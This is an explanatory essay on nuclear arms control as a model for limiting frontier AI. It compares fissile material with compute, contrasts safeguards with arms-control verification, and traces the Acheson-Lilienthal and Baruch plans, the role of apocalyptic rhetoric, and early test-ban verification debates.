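# Nuclear Arms Control as a Model for Limiting Frontier AI, and the Role of Apocalyptic Rhetoric

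## What is being compared: bombs, AI models and the ways to limit them

Under nuclear arms control agreements, rival states limit the number, type, testing or use of their nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation agreements aim to stop more states or groups from acquiring such weapons. Both depend on verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Since 2023, scientists, officials and company heads have looked to experience with these agreements for ways to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

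The comparison became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists some of the people who made it. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a domestic safety regulator with no role in holding rivals to a treaty. Others draw the comparison to speed AI up. According to the notes to Angry Planet's podcast episode *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*, the US president and the Department of Energy have repeatedly called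 American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, the earliest from 2015. These works usually cite the scale of the possible harm, the rivalry between great powers, and the fact that both technologies are dual-use (they have civilian and military uses). Few propose copying a treaty clause by clause. Many use nuclear history as a source of concepts, a record of what failed, or proof that statesmen once took radical proposals seriously. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the more practical reason that there are few other precedents. States have more than fifty years of experience verifying over a dozen nuclear agreements. Baker counts only two other major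 arms control agreements since the Second World War with verification requirements, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe.

### Making a bomb

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides the work into three stages. A state has to produce the material, build it into a warhead, and fit the warhead to an aircraft, missile or other vehicle.

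Natural uranium has to be enriched before anyone can use it in a bomb. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons, so they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. An enrichment plant therefore has to separate them by other means, such as spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent uranium-235. Above 20 percent, uranium counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers usually want 90 percent or more.

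Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. If a plant lost none of those seven, it would have to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 percent uranium-235, and only about 130 more to reach 90 percent. This is why the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* describes the step from reactor fuel to bomb material as the easier and quicker one, and why analysts watch a country's "breakout time", the time an existing enrichment plant would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon.

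Plutonium is made in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Operators then dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. The reactor can be one in an ordinary power station. Plutonium from normal commercial operation is harder to build into a weapon than plutonium from fuel that spent only a short time in the reactor, but the Office of Technology Assessment and the Union of Concerned Scientists agree that it can explode.

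A bomb needs only a small amount of fissile material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb would take, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A builder can fire two pieces of highly enriched uranium together, as in the Hiroshima bomb, or use explosives to squeeze a sphere of material evenly from all sides, as in the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Both designs also need parts such as neutron reflectors and trigger electronics. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a competent designer could be confident a simple weapon would work without a nuclear test. The basic principles of design had by then been public for decades.

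Making the material is therefore the hard step, and spending on the Manhattan Project gives an idea of how hard. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total through 1945 at $1.89 billion in the money of the time. About 84 percent went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, took about 4 percent. A later programme would probably spend a smaller share on material, since the Americans did not know which enrichment method would work and built plants for three of them at once. But making the material is still harder than designing the bomb, and governments have built their controls around that fact. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track, because they are fairly rare and give off radiation.

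### Making a frontier model

Developing a frontier model requires chips, data, algorithms and skilled staff. The chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics-processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. They supply compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. The data are enormous quantities of text, images, recordings and computer code. The algorithms are the procedures by which a model learns from the data, and the staff devise and test them.

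The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes how a model is then trained. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in many layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During a training run, the model works through examples, for instance by predicting how a passage of text continues. When it makes an error, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make similar errors less likely. After a very large number of adjustments, the weights hold patterns that no programmer wrote down. The developer then refines the model in further rounds of post-training, which have recently accounted for a growing share of the improvement in capabilities.

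Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. To turn such a number into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula:

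cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip per hour × share of the peak achieved) × price of a chip-hour

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost between $120 million and $560 million, by one estimate. This assumes chips that have a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, run at 15 to 35 percent of that peak during training, and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each. At 35 percent, the run would need about 37,000 chips for three months.

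That price covers only the final training run. Before it, a company also pays for smaller experiments, generating artificial training data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models took roughly a tenth of this. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share at about 12 and 23 percent. These estimates are very uncertain and cover only three companies, but they imply that a rule that counted only the final run would miss most of this computing.

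Training produces a file of weights, which anyone who obtains it can copy. Running the finished model, called inference, also uses compute, and it uses more now that many models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

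People who compare the two technologies usually treat compute as the counterpart of fissile material. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities, but they accept that a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, that an advanced model requires advanced chips, and that few actors have had enough of either. Compute is also the largest expense in developing a model, though by a smaller margin than fissile material was for the bomb in 1945. When Epoch AI broke down the cost of developing four earlier models, including GPT-4, chips and other hardware made up 47 to 67 percent, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy the small remainder.

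### Two kinds of checking

Anyone who wants to limit AI "as we did with nuclear weapons" has to say which nuclear limits they mean. Panda and McKeon (2026) observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI writers tend to switch freely between two forms of verification that differ in purpose and practice.

Safeguards are checks inside a single state. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and open their nuclear material to IAEA accounting and inspections. The "exclusive purpose" of these inspections, according to the treaty text quoted by the disarmament site Hiroshima for Peace, is to verify that the state is keeping its promise, so that nuclear energy does not pass from peaceful uses to weapons. States may lawfully enrich uranium for power stations, so inspectors check whether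 all of it is still where the state says it is. They try to detect anything missing soon enough for other governments to react.

Arms control verification takes place between states that have the weapons and mean to keep many of them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the numbers or types of their missiles and bombers, and each then judged for itself whether the other complied, with no agency above them. Methods varied. Under the first treaties, each side relied on its national technical means (its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors), whereas the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles allowed each side to station monitors outside the other's missile factories. Bans on nuclear tests are also in this category, though sensors far from the test site do most of the checking.

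The distinction matters when writing rules for AI. Suppose governments cap the compute that a developer may use to train one model. Inspecting a commercial data centre to check whether chips bought for ordinary business are being used for a forbidden training run is close to safeguards. If the United States and China promise each other to stay under the cap, each needs evidence of the other's compliance that its own intelligence services and legislators will believe, and each will worry most about military sites that no commercial inspector visits. An IAEA for AI would be a system of safeguards. A literal copy of the IAEA's system would send inspectors to countries that had given up frontier models and exempt the countries that were building them, because the NPT does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept safeguards.

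The consequences of a missed violation also differ. A superpower with a thousand missiles gained little by hiding ten more, while a state that diverts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium may get its first bomb.

### Apocalyptic rhetoric and four questions about it

Apocalyptic rhetoric is public language that presents a technology as able to end civilisation or humanity, whether or not the claim is true. The word "rhetoric" here does not imply exaggeration. The definition includes both the extinction statement of 2023 and a physicist's sober estimate that a full nuclear war could destroy civilisation, but not a warning that AI will put office workers out of work. The results of a warning don't show whether it was true, since a well-founded one may push governments into a treaty that fails, and an exaggerated one may have some lasting benefit.

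How the warnings affected policy is a historical question, and it breaks down into four smaller ones that apply both to the atomic debates of the 1940s and to AI today.

1. Did the rhetoric put limits on the agenda? Warnings tend to arrive together with frightening events, which makes the credit hard to assign. Baker traces the main nuclear treaties to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when a dispute over Soviet missiles in Cuba nearly led to war, and quotes a retired diplomat who took part in the NPT negotiations and called the crisis "the trigger". In such a case speeches about the end of the world may have done no more than put words to a fear that everyone already had. The case for rhetoric is stronger where the warnings came well before the event, or where the officials who acted cited them.

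2. Did it affect which measure governments chose? The belief that a technology could end humanity is compatible with a total ban, with international ownership, with a numerical cap, or with a telephone line between two capitals. Influence shows only where governments had several measures in front of them and preferred one because of the catastrophe they feared.

3. Did it change how much certainty about compliance governments demanded? Panda and McKeon argue that the graver the possible consequences of a technology, the less able governments are to keep worst cases out of their planning. The arithmetic is simple. The expected loss from cheating is the probability that a violation goes undetected multiplied by the harm it would do. If the harm is a few extra missiles, a nine-in-ten chance of detection may be plenty. If the harm is the end of humanity, one chance in a thousand of missing it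 can look unacceptable, and then the fear that makes an agreement seem necessary also makes every workable agreement seem too weak. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*, from a security research centre at Stanford, contains a related warning: people who equate AI with a nuclear attack risk repeating the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

4. Did opponents of limits use the same fear? If a weapon could decide whether a nation survives, an official can argue for building it first as easily as for banning it. Sometimes one person does both. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret, so that no one would build a bomb from it. The same year he helped to draft the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb and helped to start the American one.

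## How warnings of atomic destruction led to a plan for international ownership, 1945–1949

Physicists began warning about the atomic bomb before it was used. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that an arms race would follow unless they opened talks with the Soviet Union on controlling the technology. Neither acted on the advice. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written to find lessons for technologies such as AI.

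A second warning came from inside the Manhattan Project. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on the bomb, concluded that the military should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they lived with the vision of a "Pearl Harbor disaster, repeated in thousandfold magnification" in every major American city.

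The Franck Report of June 1945 argued for international control by ruling out the other ways to be safe. Secrecy would work for only a few years, because the basic physics was common knowledge and Soviet scientists could retrace the American work. Buying up the world's uranium would also fail, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and surely had some of its own. A larger arsenal would not help much, because a rival who feared being outgunned might strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities beforehand. The remaining option was to move people and factories out of the cities. The report estimated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more, so the country would have to scatter its industry until no area of that size was worth attacking. It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start.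 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949.

Franck and his colleagues wanted the United States to show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island before deciding whether to use it in the war. They argued that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and then dropped it on a city would have trouble persuading anyone that it wanted a ban. They sought international control, but their fear of atomic war also gave them an argument for staying ahead. If the government thought a ban unlikely, they wrote, it should put off even a demonstration, because each year of delay would lengthen the American lead.

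The Franck Report discussed control only briefly. It suggested that an international board could ration uranium ore, which would rule out nuclear power as well as bombs, or allow unlimited production and keep "exact bookkeeping on the fate of each pound of uranium mined". It called for real checks in either case, because no nation could "stake its whole existence" on the signatures of others. Army censors inked out parts of the document, and in August 1945 the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without first demonstrating the bomb.

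### The scientists' campaign

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. Between October and December 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby, and others wrote articles and gave radio talks. A group in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of what the weapons could do. In March 1946 the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a book of essays. In one essay the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan. That May Albert Einstein, as chairman of the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, sent a telegram appealing for money and warning of a "drift toward unparalleled catastrophe".

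On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would seek international control of atomic energy. Their reasons were that the bomb was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", that no adequate military defence against it existed, and that no nation could keep a monopoly of it. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out proposals.

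The scientists deserve part of the credit for getting limits onto the agenda, though probably not most of it. Their warnings of 1944 and June 1945 had almost no effect on policy until the destruction of two cities made the danger obvious. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to the recent world war, which had made people receptive to drastic political ideas, and to the founding of the United Nations. But from Hiroshima alone, Americans could as easily have concluded that they owned an excellent weapon. The scientists added two less obvious points, that there was no defence against the bomb and that it could not be kept secret for long, and the three leaders repeated both.

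### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The US secretary of state, James Byrnes, now needed a position to take to the United Nations. He appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium and every plant that could make bomb material.

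The consultants had first looked for a more modest plan. They unanimously concluded that there was "no prospect of security" in the common idea of the time, which was to outlaw the bomb, let each country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and send inspectors to check.

One difficulty was that peaceful and military nuclear work share most of their steps. Inspectors would find mines, enrichment plants and reactors operating legally, and would have to work out what the owners intended to do with the product. They would also have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, because the consultants thought no single checkpoint was reliable enough.

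Inspectors would need to know as much as the people they inspected, because atomic technology was changing quickly and nobody could search intelligently for a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle. But the consultants doubted that able scientists would want a career in auditing and policing, and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. By one estimate, it would take 300 inspectors to guard against theft from a single diffusion plant (a type of enrichment plant). Inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

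The consultants put most weight on rivalry between nations. As long as each country ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to make bombs, and that suspicion was a reason to start a secret programme. Inspectors would question a government's good faith every day, in front of its citizens. The consultants thought no police force could cope with such pressure, however ingenious its methods. The NPT later adopted roughly the arrangement they had rejected, in which countries run their own plants under inspection.

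The consultants' solution was to change what counted as a violation. If only an international body could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal, and inspectors would not need to ask why it had been opened. The consultants called the existence of such a mine a "red light". The same would apply to a reactor that made plutonium. Inspection would still matter, especially in the search for hidden mines, but inspectors would look for banned facilities instead of guessing at the purpose of permitted ones.

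### What the Authority would own

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, or building the weapon. Their list was short:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, a metal from which a reactor can make another bomb material;
- enriching uranium;
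- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

The plan called for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and hold the stockpiles. It would take over plants such as Oak Ridge and Hanford and build others elsewhere. It would also do research on bombs, so that no government could surprise it with a new kind. Countries and companies could use radioactive materials in medicine and science, and run small research reactors. Later they could also run power stations, under licence and with fuel that the Authority still owned.

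The plan for power stations depended on an idea of Oppenheimer's called denaturing. The Authority would mix its fuel with another isotope so that it could run a reactor but not explode. The consultants admitted that a government could undo this, and estimated that it might get a few weapons from one large power reactor after two or three years. Newspaper readers took denaturing for a stronger guarantee than that. Scientists corrected this impression in a follow-up statement on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, and explained that secrecy had kept them from publishing the technical facts. Denaturing turned out to work for uranium, but not for the plutonium from power stations. Zaidi and Dafoe fault the planners for relying so heavily on a speculative fix.

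The consultants did not think the Authority could stop a government from seizing the plants on its territory, because a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. So they proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". A government that seized the ones on its soil would gain no lead, because its rivals would have similar plants at home. The seizure would also be obvious at once. The consultants called it a "dramatic danger signal", and reckoned that the government would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Other nations could use that time, which is close to the modern idea of breakout time, to arm or to act together. The plan could therefore provide a warning, but it could not guarantee that nobody would ever build a bomb. Another drawback was that the Authority would have to build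 plants for bomb material in countries that had none.

The consultants' reasoning is the best evidence from the period that fear of catastrophe influenced which measure officials preferred. They turned down promises backed by inspection because an atomic attack could come by surprise and destroy whole cities. To readers who found international ownership too radical, they replied that the bomb was just as radical. But fear alone would have favored abandoning the technology and making further research a crime, as some people had suggested. The consultants rejected that idea because they expected atomic energy to provide electricity and perhaps treatments for cancer, and because they thought only an agency with constructive work to do would attract good scientists.

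Despite their fear, they did not insist on certainty. "Any plan, any system of safeguards, involves some risk", they wrote, and the question was whether that risk was worse than leaving every nation free to arm.

### Baruch's speech and Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, but soon regretted the choice. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for a report other people had written. He kept the international authority but changed other parts of the plan in four ways.

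- **Punishment.** The consultants had relied on early warning and left the response to other nations. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with atomic attack as a possibility.
- **The veto.** The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each block its decisions. Baruch wanted them to give up this right in atomic matters, so that none could shield itself from punishment.
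- **The order of steps.** A survey of uranium and other resources, including the Soviet Union's, would come first. Evatt, in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, cabled the text of Baruch's speech to the Australian government. In it the United States stops making bombs only after the other nations have agreed on a system of control, put it into operation and laid down the punishments.
- **Ownership.** Private companies would do the mining and refining. The authority would own or manage only what was "potentially dangerous to world security", and would license or inspect the rest.

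The order of steps was the smallest of Baruch's four changes. The consultants had also wanted the Authority to start with raw materials, and Acheson's committee had written in its covering letter that the United States need not stop making bombs at the outset. Baruch made the sequence firmer and tied it to punishment.

Bernard Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", he told the delegates, using "quick" in its old sense of "living". He then restated the choice as "World Peace or World Destruction" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, and the speech's opening line is still well known.

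Baruch said that "the terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them", and he therefore asked for "an international law with teeth in it". That reasoning supports punishment and, less directly, ending the veto, but it does not support his other two changes. If he had feared the end of the world above all, he would hardly have handed uranium mines back to private companies. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest more ordinary motives: Baruch wanted to be seen as the author of the plan, to limit the American loss if the Soviet Union cheated, and to keep room for private business.

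The veto clause probably did the most harm for the least gain. Commerce secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that it made no practical difference, because the only serious response to a great power breaking the treaty would be war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop the other countries from fighting one. Acheson thought much the same. Delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, although most American newspapers praised the speech. Baruch had told the public that everything depended on the clause, which left him little room to bargain it away. So his warning of world destruction did raise the demand for certainty, but on a point of little practical value. The Spectator (1946) complained instead that Baruch had given one more great speech on the horrors of the bomb, and called for "a truce to great speeches" and a close study of the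 facts.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order of Baruch's plan. Nations would first agree to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. Countries with atomic bombs, at the time only the United States, would have three months after the treaty took effect to destroy them. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, the Security Council veto would stay, and a committee under the Council would see that nations kept the agreement.

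The Soviet Union objected that Baruch's plan preserved the American monopoly while everyone else opened up. *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Wallace, although a member of Truman's cabinet, had made the same point privately in July. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to stay in the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations.

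These were fair objections, but Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault. It required the United States to give up its bombs within months and offered little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own, which it was. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Historians generally read both sides' conduct after mid-1946 as propaganda.

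In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on atomicarchive.com, describes the plan as dead by early 1947, although the debate went on. The Soviet delegation later offered to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, but the majority still wanted the controls to come first. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. By then the United States had more than a hundred bombs, up from about seven at the end of 1946.

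### Did the fear help or hurt?

Historians disagree about what the scientists' campaign achieved. Zaidi and Dafoe count the public's fear of atomic weapons and the scientists' prestige among the reasons people seriously considered such a radical plan. Paul Boyer, whose work they draw on, argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists had frightened the public but could not control how others used that fear. He argued that this fear prepared Americans to accept nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism.

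Polls from the time fit parts of both accounts. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 percent thought it would not last. In October, 67 percent wanted the main powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 percent supported control through the UN Security Council. By 1947, a majority thought the bomb made war less likely, and a majority was also willing to start an atomic war. The pollsters asked different questions each time, so these figures cannot show what the campaign changed, but a large majority already wanted secrecy before most of the campaign had taken place.

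In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic information in Canada and the United States. The reports weakened support for international control, and Truman backed away from civilian control of atomic energy at home. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project and wanted the military in charge, may have leaked the story. Scientists had spent months explaining that there was no single "atomic secret" to steal, only known physics and a great deal of industry, but few people understood this. The campaign's success probably worked against it, because the more terrible people believed the bomb to be, the more they wanted to guard its supposed secret.

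Opponents of concessions used the same fear. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that if a really enforceable ban was impossible, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Others went further. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, by one listener's account, told an audience that an American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union was the only way to prevent a far worse war later. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949) the military writer George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan, which was meant to prevent atomic war.

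But Boyer's argument goes too far if it means that fear defeated international control. Some American officers believed the opposite, that fear was making the public too soft. A report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that it could be dangerous to impress the horrors of future wars on democratic peoples while people in police states knew nothing of them. The warnings of atomic destruction had alarmed the public and a number of officials, but few of the men who could have made a deal. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman believed in a long monopoly. Stalin does not seem to have feared either the bomb or an arms race.

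### One failure with many causes

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had so many causes that removing one or two would not have changed the result. Stalin wanted a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. American officials saw their bombs as the answer to a much larger Soviet army in Europe. Because only the United States had the weapon, any sequence of steps toward international control would have put one side at a disadvantage. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure American officials would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Meanwhile the two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a quite different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been equally strong.

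Their case is persuasive, though it is weaker on the Soviet side, where they admit they had less historical research to draw on. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* support them as far as they go. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Wu was harder on the Americans. She thought they relied too much on a technical scheme and paid too little attention to Soviet needs. Both judgements can be true, since a better offer would have been worth making even if Stalin would probably still have refused it.

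If so, the plan would have failed even if Baruch's speech had been calmer, and we can learn little from the collapse of the talks about the effects of apocalyptic rhetoric. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they advise readers to learn from the decisions along the way and not mainly from the outcome. The failure of 1946 is therefore poor evidence that international ownership can never work, for atomic energy or for anything else. The decisions are better evidence, but they are mixed. Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, formally proposed to hand them over to an international system, which no government would have considered a year earlier. But public support for the idea had already dropped in February 1946, within weeks of the first reports about spies.

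## Which fears led to which treaties, 1954–1987

Talks on international ownership ended in 1949, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty regulating their nuclear competition until 1963. They signed several more by 1987. Public warnings in those decades mixed four fears: that fallout from bomb tests was making people ill, that the other side would attack without warning, that many more countries would get the bomb, and that a full nuclear war would break out. Different measures followed each fear, so the period allows comparisons that the single failure of the 1940s does not.

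### Fallout and the campaign against testing

On 28 February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons (8 million tons of TNT) and got 15. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, an annotated collection of declassified documents, compare the blast to a thousand Hiroshima bombs. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after a nuclear explosion, covered about 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to human life. It sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one crewman's death.

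Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The explosions produced strontium-90, which settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's bones and teeth. Researchers in St. Louis asked parents for their children's baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in the teeth as one born in 1950. The Becker Medical Library at Washington University, whose dental school did the testing, says early results helped persuade President Kennedy to negotiate a treaty. That may be so, but he cannot have seen the 50-fold figure, because children born in 1963 kept their baby teeth until about 1969.

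Organised protest grew after 1957, when critics of testing founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) reports that by late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the pause in testing then in force. Officials were already worried about opinion in 1954, when President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". That autumn the three nuclear powers stopped testing and opened talks on a permanent ban. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Kennedy seems to have worried about fallout more than the people around him did. At a meeting in April 1962 everyone "but the President"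 seemed to think that radiation in milk "was no real problem", according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the American records.

Most warnings about fallout concerned cancer and genetic damage rather than the apocalypse. A 2001 US government study tentatively linked the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths. Novelists and film-makers, however, imagined fallout ending the world. In *On the Beach* (1959), it drifts south after a nuclear war and kills the last people in Australia. The State Department and the US Information Agency worried that the film would lead audiences towards "radical solutions" and away from "practical safeguarded disarmament measures". The campaign itself had a practical demand, which was to stop the tests.

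### Three inspections or seven

Distant instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the air or the sea, but a deep underground test leaves only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. In 1958 Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to send scientists to Geneva to work out whether anyone could tell underground tests from earthquakes.

The scientists accepted one method for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake the rock slips, and the ground at some stations first moves down. But small explosions produce weak signals, whose first movement is hard to read against background noise. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, also note that the scientists had data from only one underground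 nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada.

American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations around the world. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110. Both sides accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 stations, which would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events of that size, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

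American confidence in the system soon fell, partly because of a mistake. Air Force analysts studied a new series of underground tests and concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva scientists had assumed. Their figures were far too high, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, also argued that a country could cheat by setting off a test in an enormous cavity, which would muffle it. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a muffled 100-kiloton explosion might look like half a kiloton. He said the United States would have almost no chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons unless it inspected some 1,715 tremors a year. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Others doubted that anyone could dig such a cavity, which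 would need a volume of about a million cubic metres for even a 10-kiloton test.

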